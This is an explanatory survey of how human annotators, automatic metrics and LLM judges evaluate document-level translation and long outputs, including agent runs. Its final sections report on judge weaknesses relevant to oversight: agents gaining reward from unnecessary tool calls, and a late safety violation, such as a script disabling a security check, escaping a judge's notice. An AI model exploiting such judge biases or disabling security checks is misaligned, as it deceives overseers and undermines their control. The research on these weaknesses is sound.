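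The BLONDE metric, which was built from this analysis, counts names, verb tenses, pronouns and connectives in the machine translation and compares the counts with those in a human reference. If the reference has "this bearded man was her newlywed husband" and the machine translation has "is" instead of "was", the verb forms don't match and the score falls. The human translator has already read the whole chapter and chosen the right tense, so the metric can detect the error without analysing the story. This method works only when a reference exists, and it also penalizes acceptable translations that make different choices.

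### How often context changes a judgment

*Context is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* (Kim, 2025) offers evidence that context affects overall scores less than these error counts suggest. The study evaluated English-to-Korean translations with a protocol called H-FALCON, which lists nine skills that depend on context, such as keeping references consistent, choosing the right level of politeness and connecting ideas logically. Two professional translators evaluated 300 sentences with the documents available. For each sentence, they chose the relevant skills and rated the translation low, medium or high on each. They also gave each sentence a conventional error score and a "holistic" score out of 10, meant to cover both the sentence and its place in the document.

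Both judges found at least one skill relevant in every sentence. Kim concludes that all sentences depend on context, contrary to earlier estimates that only some do. But judges are inclined to select something from a form that lists nine skills, so this part of the result is weak evidence.

Kim then tested how well the ratings predicted the holistic scores. The context skills alone explained 11% of the variation (R², averaged over the two judges). Adding the conventional sentence score raised this to 54%. Kim puts the contribution of document-level evaluation to holistic scores at about 10%.

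That figure comes from the context skills alone, and the two kinds of rating may overlap, so isolating what context adds would also require knowing how much the sentence score explains by itself. The judges also disagreed about the value of context. Better handling of how speakers address each other went with higher holistic scores from one judge and lower scores from the other. Most importantly, the judges gave the "holistic" scores sentence by sentence. No one rated a complete document, so the study cannot show how much a changing product name would matter to a reader of the whole text. R² also measures what accounts for ordinary differences between scores, so a failure that ruins one document in a hundred hardly affects it.

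Even so, the result fits the error analysis of the 2018 articles. Much of what makes a translation better or worse is visible within the sentence, so an evaluation that ignores context can still rank most translations sensibly. Sentence-level and document-level judgments diverge when the remaining differences between good systems are mostly in coherence.

### Automatic metrics on longer passages

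Developers can score documents without human annotators by applying a sentence-trained metric to longer stretches of text. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) tested whether a metric used this way can detect failures of coherence. The researchers made a damaged copy of each of a set of translations from English into French, Spanish and German, then checked how often a metric scored the original higher, where guessing would give 50%. Some damage was visible locally, such as a missing or repeated sentence. Other changes were meant to leave each sentence acceptable but make the document less coherent, for example by shifting between past tenses or replacing a repeated word with a synonym.

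The documents averaged 11 sentences. Each metric scored overlapping windows of one, three, six or nine sentences, and the document's score was the mean of its window scores. With single sentences, nearly all the metrics were at least 90% accurate at scoring the original above a version with sentences missing, repeated or out of order. They did worse with larger windows. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to list errors, detected missing sentences with 93% accuracy in three-sentence windows and 75% in nine-sentence ones. Dahan and colleagues attribute most of the decline to dilution, since the damaged sentence makes up a smaller part of what the metric scores at once.

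When the damage was to coherence, however, COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that compares the translation only with the source, improved as the window grew. For inconsistent vocabulary, its accuracy rose from 38% with single sentences to 58% with nine, which is still close to guessing. BERTScore, which compares the translation with a human reference, scored 79% at both lengths because it matches words. The original word appeared in the reference in 56% of cases and the substitute in only 4.5%, so the metric penalised the substitute without having to detect the inconsistency.

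None of the eight metrics reliably measured coherence, and windows of about three sentences were the best compromise between the two kinds of damage. But some of the apparent failures may be reasonable. In one example, the damaged French version calls an economic crisis *la crise* in one sentence and *la tourmente* ("the turmoil") in another. Many editors would accept that as stylistic variation, whereas changing a product's name would confuse readers. The test also ran GEMBA-MQM on GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind current ones. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, describes a shift from metrics such as MetricX, which no longer track human scores well, to strong language models as judges.

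*NVIDIA-NeMo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of scoring translated documents. One splits each document into sentences, scores these with MetricX and averages the results. The other has a language model, Qwen3, mark errors in the complete text. Across three language pairs, Qwen3's document scores had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with human scores, against 0.28 for the averaged sentence scores. This seems to favour judging the whole document at once, but the researchers calculated the human document scores by adding up errors that annotators had marked in separate segments. They warn that these annotators may have underreported problems between segments. The experiment therefore tests which method better reproduces a sum of segment scores, and cannot show whether either method finds problems that the sum leaves out.

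### Why WMT returned to segment scores

Before 2019, WMT annotators usually judged single sentences in random order. One reason, according to Läubli and colleagues, was that a document takes many times longer to read than a sentence and yields only one score. The other was that systems translated each sentence separately, so any coherence between sentences was luck, and rewarding it would have added noise to the comparison of systems.

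The document scores that WMT collected in 2019 showed the widest gap between human and machine translation, but Kim recounts that their low statistical power often left systems tied. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference, and it depends on the number of judgments. If people prefer system A to system B in 60% of documents, an evaluation needs about 195 untied comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% threshold. At eight sentences per document, the same amount of reading would yield about 1,560 sentence comparisons, enough to detect a preference as small as 53.5% if the judgments are independent.

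Scoring sentences thus measures small differences more precisely, but it may measure the wrong thing. If two systems differ mainly in how consistently they use names, judging sentences in isolation will give a precise but misleading estimate that the systems barely differ.

WMT compromised by keeping segment scores but showing annotators more of the document. Some campaigns displayed neighbouring segments and others the complete text, and in 2024 the organisers extended the context to ten consecutive sentences. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* how the conference then gave systems entire documents to translate, so they could use context from any part of the text. The organisers divided these documents into segments of roughly 100 words, each containing one or more paragraphs. For most languages, annotators saw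 several segments on screen and gave each one an ESA score. A system's result was the plain average of its segment scores.

In long texts, a fault between segments has little effect on this average. WMT25's English literary material was two chapters of about 42 segments each. If an annotator took 30 points off one segment because a character's name had changed, the chapter's mean would fall by about 0.7 points. For two language pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional annotators used MQM instead. To limit fatigue, the organisers gave them no more than 12 source sentences at a time and treated each literary excerpt as a separate document. An annotator could therefore find a contradiction between two excerpts only by remembering the earlier one.

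Literary texts received the highest scores of any domain at WMT25, which surprised the organisers. One explanation is that they selected the hardest passages for news, speech and social media, but not for literature. Kocmi and colleagues also suggest that marking errors may reward a translation that has no mistakes but misses the author's voice. On the question of human parity, human translations finished in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. That result is based on average segment scores, and after the experience of 2019 it would be premature to assume that whole-document verdicts would agree.

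WMT26 kept the document-level test set and the segment scores. In a trial of its new side-by-side protocol by Zouhar and colleagues, annotators who saw three translations on screen instead of one needed 54 seconds per segment instead of 78, and the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same segment fell from 20 points to 17. The documents in that trial had at most four segments, so it did not test consistency over long texts. A 17-point disagreement is also large enough to hide a modest deduction for an inconsistent name in any one segment.

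For the 2026 task, WMT (2026) also planned to give systems instructions with each text, possibly including a glossary, and to have annotators count a failure to follow them as an error. A glossary could make some cross-segment failures detectable within a single segment. If it gives "City Cycle Card" as the required name, "Urban Bike Pass" is wrong in the third sentence of the bicycle article, whatever the first sentence says. This works for terms that someone has listed in advance, but not for a contradiction or a missing caveat.

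Metric developers have little incentive to go further, since WMT26 checks their metrics' segment scores only against human scores for segments and whole systems. One entry did include a dedicated consistency check. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that the check changed 10.1% of 26,885 scores but barely changed the ranking of translation systems. The systems may have been about equally inconsistent, or the check may have found real differences that averaging diluted. The developers had no human scores to determine which explanation was right.

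## Showing the whole document but scoring its parts

WMT annotators can read the surrounding document while they score a segment, but they may not judge the document as a whole. Kim and colleagues tested whether annotators who see a whole document take its coherence into account when scoring. They assembled documents from the output of several translation systems, so that neighbouring segments did not fit together, and gave them to annotators along with ordinary ones. The assembled documents should have scored lower if annotators were judging the document as well as its parts, but they scored slightly higher.

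### One translation in three settings

Every translated segment appeared in three conditions. In the isolated condition, the annotator saw only that segment and its source. In the coherent condition, the annotator saw a complete document translated by one system. In the mixed condition, the document kept the same layout and the same source segments in the same order, but a program had picked each segment's translation at random from the different systems. Annotators followed ESA in all three conditions.

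Korean makes the mixing easy to notice because the verb at the end of each sentence shows how formally the writer is addressing the reader. In one social-media document, a single system used the plain style for three segments in a row. The mixed version of the same passage switched from plain to formal polite to informal polite, though there was no reason in the English for the change. Mixing also made terms and the forms of names inconsistent within a passage.

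The material was 307 segments from 23 news, social-media and literary documents in the WMT25 English-to-Korean test set. Nine machine systems and one human translated each segment, which makes 3,070 translations. Two annotators scored each translation in each of the three conditions, producing 18,420 annotations. The official evaluation had used MQM for this language pair, so the researchers collected ESA scores from scratch. Ten professional translators, all native Korean speakers, did the annotation in March and April 2026.

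The translators did not know that some documents were mixed, but their guidelines told them to check for coherence. Terms, names and levels of politeness had to stay consistent and sentences had to follow logically, and the guidelines included a worked Korean example of each. The translators were to mark any such fault and lower the segment's score. ESA's original guidelines require much less, so this was a favourable test of the protocol.

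Write s for the isolated part of a segment's score and c for the adjustment for context. The same translations appear in coherent and mixed documents, so s cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other:

(s + c_coherent) − (s + c_mixed) = c_coherent − c_mixed

If annotators mark segments down for clashing with their neighbours, c_mixed should be lower than c_coherent and the difference should be positive.

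### Testing for the absence of a difference

| | Isolated | Coherent | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 85.56 | 86.11 | 86.93 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Segments with no errors marked | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Marked errors near a segment's edge | 50.3% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Seconds per segment | 76 | 61 | 56 |

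An ordinary significance test cannot show that two conditions are the same. It assumes there is no difference, and a nonsignificant result may just mean that the study was too small to detect one.

Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, the smallest difference the researchers would care about. They then run two tests, one against the possibility that coherent documents score higher by the margin or more, and one against the possibility that mixed documents do. They can call the conditions equivalent only if they reject both possibilities. At the usual 5% threshold, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 3 points, an interval from −10 to +8 points would show neither a difference nor equivalence.

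Kim and colleagues set the equivalence margin at 3 points, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. Their main comparison used 308 matched pairs, each containing the same segment's scores in a coherent and a mixed document. Segments scored 1.00 point lower on average in the coherent documents, with a 90% interval from −2.05 to +0.04, so the two conditions are equivalent within the margin. The comparisons with isolated segments also showed equivalence.

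A margin of 3 points is generous for this purpose. The documents averaged about 13 segments, so an annotator could take 35 points off one segment of every mixed document and lower the mean by only 2.7. The margin is also larger than many of the gaps WMT is meant to measure. In coherent documents, the best machine system led the next-best one by 2.81 points and the human translation by 0.19.

The interval is more informative than the margin because its upper end, +0.04, allows almost no average penalty on mixed documents, whatever margin one prefers. That upper end may be somewhat too low, because the scores come from only ten people and 23 documents and are not fully independent. Even so, mixed documents scored higher on average, the opposite of what one would expect if ESA captured coherence, and Kim and colleagues could not explain why.

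The error counts are less clear. In matched comparisons, annotators marked 0.15 more errors per segment in mixed documents (interval 0.05 to 0.25), or about two more in a 13-segment document. This difference is well inside the preset margin of 0.5 errors, but it is in the expected direction and its interval excludes zero. Annotators may therefore have recorded a little of the incoherence as minor errors without lowering their scores.

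Kim and colleagues also expected marks to cluster where two segments meet, since that is where the system changes. They counted the marks in the first or last fifth of each segment and found the same share, about half, in all three conditions. Leaving out the first and last segments of each document, or counting only major errors, made no difference. This is weaker evidence than the scores, however, because annotators would have no particular reason to mark some faults near a boundary. If a segment uses the wrong level of politeness, every sentence in it does, and an inconsistent name can occur anywhere.

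### Rankings of systems

The averages hide larger movements for individual systems, as this selection shows.

| Translation by | Isolated | Coherent | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.63 | 91.97 | 91.05 |
| Human | 89.20 | 91.78 | 91.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.45 | 89.16 | 88.90 |
| GemTrans | 86.40 | 82.80 | 86.47 |
| IRB-MT | 81.45 | 85.13 | 82.23 |
| Yolu | 80.93 | 79.25 | 82.77 |

GemTrans scored 3.7 points higher when its segments were moved from coherent documents to mixed ones, while IRB-MT scored 2.9 points lower. An individual system's score can therefore differ between the two setups even when they are equivalent on average.

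Kim and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Five of the 45 pairs were in opposite orders, so tau is (40 − 5)/45 = 0.778. When the researchers resampled the documents, the confidence interval ran from 0.539 to 0.911, so the rankings failed the test, which had required the lower end to reach 0.667.

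They attribute the reversals to near-ties and rely instead on groups of systems that are statistically hard to tell apart. The groups look similar, with the same leaders and the same system in last place. But not every reversal is a near-tie. IRB-MT beat Yolu by 5.9 points in coherent documents and trailed it by half a point in mixed ones.

Even stable rankings would provide little information about coherence. If annotators took 10 points off every segment in a mixed document, all the systems' scores would drop together and their order would stay the same. The ranking result matters more to someone choosing a system, but the study is inconclusive about whether that choice depends on how the segments were shown.

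### Readers could tell the difference

The annotators might have given equal scores because the mixed documents seemed consistent to them. To check, Kim and colleagues first had three linguistics students compare translations from pairs of systems with similar official rankings. The students saw a difference in quality in 85 to 94% of judgments, so the mixed documents did combine distinct translations. But two translations can differ in quality and still fit together, so the mixed documents weren't necessarily inconsistent.

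The main control therefore tested whole passages. Three researchers in the field read 102 pairs of passages, each pair covering the same six consecutive segments. One passage came from a single system and the other was mixed. The single system also contributed to the mixed passage, which kept their average quality roughly equal. Without knowing how the passages were made, the readers chose the one that seemed to come from a single consistent translator. They picked the single-system passage in 89 of the 102 pairs (87.3%), where guessing would give 50%.

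The readers also agreed with each other far more than the ESA annotators did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.73 for the readers and below 0.25 in every condition for the ESA scores. People agree more easily on a choice between two passages than on a number from 0 to 100, but the gap suggests that consistency is not entirely subjective.

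Of the four points at which an evaluation can lose a failure, only the question and the record could explain this loss. The view was adequate, because the annotators had the whole document on screen and readers can detect the inconsistency in passages of only six segments. Aggregation did not cause the loss, because the deductions were already missing from the segment scores before averaging. ESA annotators were asked how good each segment was and recorded a score for each one, whereas readers in the control were asked about consistency and could answer for the whole passage.

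The control changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects. It also used different people, who saw two versions side by side and knew what to compare. It shows that the inconsistency was noticeable, but not that the ten translators noticed it. Some may have concentrated on the current segment and missed the inconsistency with neighbouring segments, while others may have seen it and thought it too slight to penalise.

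Kim and colleagues mostly blame the way faults are recorded, and conclude that annotators can see failures the protocol doesn't capture. The guidelines did tell the translators doing the annotation to mark such faults and lower a segment's score. But in the passage that moves through three levels of politeness, each segment is acceptable on its own, so the annotator has to decide which one is wrong or mark down all three for a fault that none of them has individually. A separate score for the document would avoid that choice, but Kim and colleagues deliberately left one out to test ESA as WMT uses it.

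Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) describe Pearmut, the annotation tool used for the experiment and for WMT26. They distinguish an interface, which is what annotators see and click on, from a protocol, which sets the rules for what they assess and how. Pearmut already supports a comment box and additional sliders for qualities the organiser chooses. The software would therefore have allowed a document score, and ESA's lack of one is a decision about the protocol.

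### Did the annotators use the context?

Kim and colleagues argue that seeing the document changed how the annotators worked, even though the average score stayed the same. For their main evidence, they averaged the segment scores for each document-system pair in each condition, then fitted straight lines to test how well isolated scores predicted the others. Isolated scores explained 52% of the variation in mixed scores but only 20% of the variation in coherent ones. They interpret this as annotators using the context when it made sense and otherwise judging each segment separately.

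A simpler possible explanation is that some annotators are stricter than others. The same two people scored each coherent document from beginning to end, so if one of them was strict, every segment of that system's translation would have received lower scores. In the isolated condition, the segments of a document went to different annotators, and in the mixed condition, one system's segments were spread across several documents. Strictness would therefore tend to average out in those two conditions but not in the coherent one. The workload fits this account. Ten annotators completed 706 tasks each, and the total of 7,060 is exactly the sum of 6,140 isolated segments, 460 coherent documents and 460 mixed ones.

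Differences in strictness would make coherent scores harder to predict even if nobody used the context. They could also explain why GemTrans and IRB-MT scored about the same in isolation and in mixed documents but moved several points in coherent ones. Alternatively, annotators may have formed an overall impression of each system's document and let it influence the segment scores. In that case, ESA scores would reflect some document-level information, but the gains and losses would cancel out across systems. With two annotators per document, the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

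Kim and colleagues consider whether the extra variation is just noise. They point out that noise should reduce agreement everywhere, whereas annotators of coherent documents agreed least about individual segments (an alpha of 0.15, against 0.17 for isolated segments and 0.23 for mixed documents) and most about document averages (0.19, against 0.15 and 0.13). The order of the document figures stayed the same after they adjusted for each annotator's scoring habits. But two annotators of a coherent document always scored the same segments, while in the other conditions their averages could cover different ones, which would lower agreement for reasons unrelated to context. The researchers acknowledge this problem for mixed documents and treat the agreement figures as supporting evidence only.

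The way segments were displayed affected how long annotators took. They spent 76 seconds on an isolated segment, 61 on a segment in a coherent document and 56 on one in a mixed document. The drop from 76 to 61 seconds is unsurprising, because someone who has just read the previous paragraph needs less time to understand the next. Mixed documents took no longer than coherent ones overall, which suggests that annotators weren't stopping to work out why the style kept changing. They were slightly slower on mixed documents for social media, at 60 seconds instead of 57, but 12 seconds faster for literary texts.

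### What the automatic metrics add

The paper also reports that 14 automatic metrics failed to separate coherent from mixed documents. Much of this failure follows from how the metrics work, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

Six of the 14 metrics score each segment independently. Kim and colleagues note in an appendix that such metrics must give identical results for isolated and coherent documents, because the calculation doesn't include the surrounding text. Results for mixed documents are almost identical too, because these documents draw on the same pool of translations and a segment's score does not change when it moves to another document. A system's average can shift only through small differences in which translations the program drew, or through randomness in the metric. These six metrics therefore could not have detected the mixing, and their near-identical rankings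 are no evidence about whether metrics can recognise coherence.

The other eight take in more of the document, but several have problems of their own:

- The document version of xCOMET reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so it cut off most of the text. Its scores fell to about 0.16, when 0.5 to 0.9 is normal for single segments. Kim and colleagues discount this result.
- The two document versions of MetricX also cut off long texts. They passed the equivalence test with a margin of 3 points on a 25-point scale, while the segment versions had to meet a margin of 0.5. Neither document version would have passed at 0.5. Kim and colleagues read both differences as favouring the mixed documents.
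- SLIDE averages scores over overlapping windows of text, so it can miss inconsistencies between distant segments.
- FALCON prompts a language model with the full document and nine criteria related to context. In the original design, which Kim describes, the model rates individual sentences on three selected criteria and the ratings are then combined. Kim found that the models' choice of criteria matched those of professional translators only moderately well.

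Mixed documents also make it hard to rank systems, because a single score for a document written by several systems does not measure any one of them. Kim and colleagues recognise this and leave document-level metrics out of their main comparison with human rankings.

In that comparison, every segment-level metric agreed better with the human ranking from mixed documents than with the one from coherent documents. For chrF, which counts matching strings of characters, tau was 0.67 with the coherent ranking and 0.89 with the mixed one. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that human and metric scores agree best when both are based on segments in isolation. The same pattern could appear if some annotators were stricter than others, because that would make the coherent ranking less reliable.

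The damaged translations that Dahan and colleagues used are a better test of metrics, and a few results were more encouraging. When the researchers replaced conjunctions with near-synonyms that fitted the argument less well, MetricX-24 preferred the original 50% of the time when given one sentence and 62% when given nine. For shifts between past tenses, its accuracy rose from 67% to 74%. Some metrics can therefore make limited use of context, which the mixed-document experiment was poorly suited to show.

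### How far the result extends

The human result is the stronger part of the study, but it covers only one language pair. Kim and colleagues chose Korean because its politeness levels and frequently omitted subjects make coherence especially visible, so coherence problems should have been easiest to detect with ESA there. That is a reason to expect similar results in other languages, though nobody has yet repeated the experiment with them.

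It also covers only one protocol. MQM's category for inconsistent terms might prompt annotators to look for them. The side-by-side display at WMT26 may also help, because the control suggests that comparing versions makes inconsistency easier to spot. Whether it also lowers the scores is unknown.

Mixing makes only the style, terms and names inconsistent, because the content and its order remain those of the source. A mixed document won't contradict itself or leave out a required section unless one of the systems made that mistake, and then the coherent documents contain it too. Kim and colleagues argue that a protocol that misses such dense inconsistency is unlikely to detect the sparser kind that occurs naturally. This is plausible for the same sort of fault, but a rarer fault can be more serious. An annotator might overlook ten changes of politeness and still penalise one changed name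 that makes a reader think the article is about two different people.

Literary text, where coherence arguably matters most, supplied 44.6% of the annotations, but they all come from two documents. The difference between coherent and mixed scores ranged from +0.79 in news, the only type of text where coherent documents scored higher, to −1.00 in literature. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.78 for news, 0.64 for social media and 0.56 for literature. This might mean that context influences literary judgments more, but the intervals overlap heavily, and two documents are too few to tell.

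### Training on scores like these

Kim and colleagues trained no models, so any implications of their result for learned metrics and reward models are inferred. They expect that a model trained on segment-based scores will, at best, have the same limits as those scores.

A metric like COMET is trained with squared error, so its best possible prediction is the average score that people give to texts of that kind. If people give coherent and mixed documents the same average score, the best prediction is the same for both. A larger model or a longer input would not help, because a metric that penalised the mixed document would fit those scores less well. A translation system trained with that metric as its reward would then get no extra reward for keeping its style and terms consistent.

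Kocmi and colleagues report that some WMT25 participants used GEMBA-ESA, a prompted language model that imitates ESA, directly as a reward model. The organisers ran all their metrics one paragraph at a time.

This argument simplifies how metrics are trained. Metrics usually start from language models already trained on a great deal of coherent text, and they may keep some sensitivity to coherence that the human scores neither reward nor penalise. In real data, systems that write better sentences may also write more consistent documents, so a metric could learn to favour consistency as a sign of quality. Much of the existing training data also comes from protocols other than ESA. The argument applies most directly to reward models trained on scores that people gave to separate parts of an output. It applies much less to those trained on choices between complete responses, where, as in the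 control, the person judges the whole text.

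## Judging a long output in one pass

The readers who recognised the mixed passages judged only six segments at a time. A judge of a whole report or agent run has far more to take in and may overlook faults that would be obvious in a short piece. An annotator who scores each of the medicine leaflet's 100 sentences records a low score for the one wrong dose, even though the mean dilutes it. A judge who reads the leaflet in one pass and writes a single assessment may not mention the dose. Most of the evidence on this weakness concerns LLM judges, which are language models prompted to evaluate an output.

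### The same translations at three lengths

Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, gave LLM judges the same translations in pieces of different sizes. The translations, from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese, came from WMT's 2024 metrics task, for which annotators had marked MQM errors. The judge saw either one segment of one or a few sentences, a complete document, or five randomly chosen documents joined together. Source and translation together averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, respectively. A judge that was equally thorough at every length would find about the same errors in all three conditions.

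The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in versions from October and November 2024. They received a variant of the GEMBA-MQM prompt that adds a request for a brief explanation of each error. They listed fewer errors as the input grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer averaged about 300 tokens when it checked a whole English-to-German document in one pass, while its answers for the separate segments of a document added up to about 1,000 tokens.

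Domhan and Zhu also found that rankings of systems got worse as the input grew. With longer inputs, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, as judges, put a smaller share of system pairs in the same order as the human annotators did. Missing errors would do little harm to these rankings if the judge missed the same share for each system.

The human labels for the longer texts were the segment labels joined together, so the experiment tested whether a judge given a long text still finds the errors that people marked segment by segment. It did not specifically test errors that depend on the rest of the document, such as a changing name. The longest condition joined five unrelated documents, so it had the disadvantages of length without the main benefit of seeing more text.

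### Asking about one sentence at a time

Domhan and Zhu suspected that language models tend to give short answers. In a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of the responses were shorter than 516 tokens, about half the length needed for a full list of errors in one document. The simplest remedy was to show the judge longer answers, so they replaced the original prompt's three single-segment worked examples with five about as long as the input. This barely increased the number of errors found, and the rankings still got worse as the input got longer. Asking for an overall score after the list of errors did not help with long texts either.

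Focus-sentence prompting worked better. The judge receives the full source and the full translation, but the prompt marks one sentence of the translation and asks only for the errors in that sentence. The procedure repeats for each sentence, which requires many more passes. The judge has to find the matching part of the source itself, so the method also works when a translator has merged or split sentences. With this prompt, the number of errors the judges reported stayed much steadier across the three lengths, especially for GPT-4o, and so did the rankings. On long documents, the passages the judges marked also overlapped more with those that people had marked, so the judges weren't just reporting more false errors.

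Domhan and Zhu also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples of mixed length from WMT's 2023 data: 35,472 segments, 6,530 documents and 1,305 groups of five documents. This kept the error counts and rankings steady, even though only one of the three test language pairs was in the training data. On segments and single documents, the fine-tuned model listed fewer errors than the other methods but still ranked systems well, so listing more errors isn't necessarily better.

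Focus-sentence prompting puts the judge in much the same position as an ESA annotator, so it may recover local errors but still miss the kind of inconsistency that Kim and colleagues' annotators did not penalise. Domhan and Zhu also note that if the translation omits a whole sentence, the judge never receives a prompt about it, so they prefer fine-tuning where possible.

### Finding the first error in an agent's run

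Agent runs pose a similar problem, because a judge may have to check dozens of actions against the instructions and tool results. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models label every step of a run in one pass. The label is +1 for a correct and useful step, 0 for a neutral or exploratory one, and −1 for a wrong or harmful one. The benchmark contains 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps, from tasks such as web research and customer service. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

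The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly, but it identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The gap was wider on longer runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, the models' step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, while their accuracy at finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower.

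Part of the difference follows from what the two measures require. To place the first error at step k, a judge must clear all k − 1 earlier steps and then catch step k. If it judges each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of success is:

P(correct first error) = pᵏ

If a judge has a 95% chance of assessing each step correctly, independently of the other steps, it has an 86% chance of correctly locating a first error at step 3 but only a 54% chance at step 12. First-error accuracy can therefore fall with length even if the judge's per-step accuracy stays the same.

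Step accuracy is also more forgiving because, under the labelling rule, every later step that depends on a mistake also counts as wrong until the agent corrects it. Suppose a 16-step run goes wrong at step 4 and never recovers. A judge that notices only at step 7 still gets 13 of the 16 labels right, or 81%. The three missed steps may be the ones that matter for oversight, because the agent may have deleted a file or sent an email during them.

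Longer runs were also generally more likely to contain an error in these datasets. Failed runs averaged 7.8 steps on the web-research tasks, compared with 4.0 for successful runs, and 15.8 steps on the customer-service tasks, compared with 12.6. In one of the four datasets, however, successful runs were longer. The models tended to label steps as correct, which leads to mistakes only in runs that contain errors.

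### Choosing between two long runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests how well a judge evaluates whole agent runs. Each of its 1,171 items contains two runs on the same task with the same tools, and the judge must choose the better one. Language models supplied the reference verdicts. Two people also independently judged 291 of the pairs and mostly agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.86, depending on the type of task).

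The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96% across seven categories, where guessing would give 50%. No judge was best in every category. GPT-5 chose correctly in 84.8% of the pairs that tested whether an agent refused harmful requests, but in only 45.8% of those with difficult planning over several user requests. An imperfect judge can still be useful. When Qwen-Plus picked one of four runs by another agent on a separate tool-use benchmark, the agent scored 55.1, compared with 48.7 when the first run was always used. Always picking the best run would have given 61.5.

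Wang and colleagues report that accuracy holds up on inputs below 4,000 tokens and collapses above 32,000, where several judges do worse than chance. But their length statistics suggest that few inputs are that long. The longest single run has 29,622 tokens, including the request and the tool descriptions, so an input can exceed 32,000 only if it contains two runs. Those runs must average more than 16,000 tokens, but the average is about 6,500 even in the category with the longest runs. The steepest part of the accuracy drop is therefore probably based on few pairs.

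The LLM judges, however, were more accurate on the longest runs than on the shortest. They averaged 60.2% on runs of one to five turns, 71.8% on runs of 16 to 20 and 65.8% on runs of more than 30. The accuracy of reward models that score each run separately fell from 56.8% on the shortest runs to 52.0% on the longest.

Judges do poorly on short runs partly because many of these runs come from tasks for which the agent has no suitable tool. The agent should answer such a request directly or admit that it can't help. Wang and colleagues observed that judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls instead, a preference they call effort bias. An agent trained with such a judge could earn a higher reward by making tool calls it doesn't need.

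Judges also often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long run if it came after a series of harmless, successful turns. For example, an agent might help with ten ordinary programming tasks and then write a script that disables a security check. The violation is visible in the last exchange alone, so the earlier good work would not affect a judge that saw only that exchange.

A judge that sees the whole run can still fail to connect its parts. When a user changed a request midway, weaker judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan, even though they could see both the new instruction and the outdated action. These observations are qualitative, and the safety category has only 51 pairs, so they identify weaknesses but don't show how common those weaknesses are.

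### When judges fail successful runs

Length can also make a judge too strict. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert verdicts. The analysis reports each judge's sensitivity, the share of successful runs that the judge marks as successful.

| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Longest third of runs |
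|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

On the longest runs, the AER judge marked more than four out of five successful runs as failures. A judge that rejects nearly every long run would also have low sensitivity, so this is not evidence that the judge overlooked faults. The longest third includes runs that reached a length limit, which a judge might take as a sign of failure. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis and do not claim that length alone caused the drop in sensitivity.

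The drop makes it difficult to compare agents fairly. Evaluators often measure a judge's sensitivity s and its specificity t, the share of failed runs that it correctly rejects, and use them to correct the success rate p that the judge reports:

corrected rate = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose a judge has an average sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, and two agents each complete half of their tasks. One agent's runs are short, and the judge's sensitivity on them is 0.85, so it passes 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 47.5% of them. The other agent's runs are long, and the judge's sensitivity on them is 0.2, so it passes 15%. Correcting both pass rates with the average sensitivity gives 75% and 10%, when the true success rate is 50% for both agents. In the AgentRewardBench data, the same kind of correction left agents' success rates between 18.6 points too low and 9.7 points too high.

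### Newer judges and longer reports

More recent models still have trouble judging long outputs, but their accuracy does not always fall as length increases. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgments of research reports, scientific surveys, stories and other texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. They divided each of six datasets into quarters by length and tested Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 without giving them scoring criteria or reference answers.

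The judge models generally agreed less with the experts on longer outputs when judging the surveys, one of two sets of research reports, and long chains of reasoning whose final answer they had to check. On the other set of reports, all four models did better on the second-shortest quarter than on the shortest or longest quarter. Some models did better on longer creative writing, and the medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

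In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on software and field simulation in general, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The amount of relevant-looking material seems to have counted for more than the failure to address most of the question, which a whole-output judgment should be well suited to catch.

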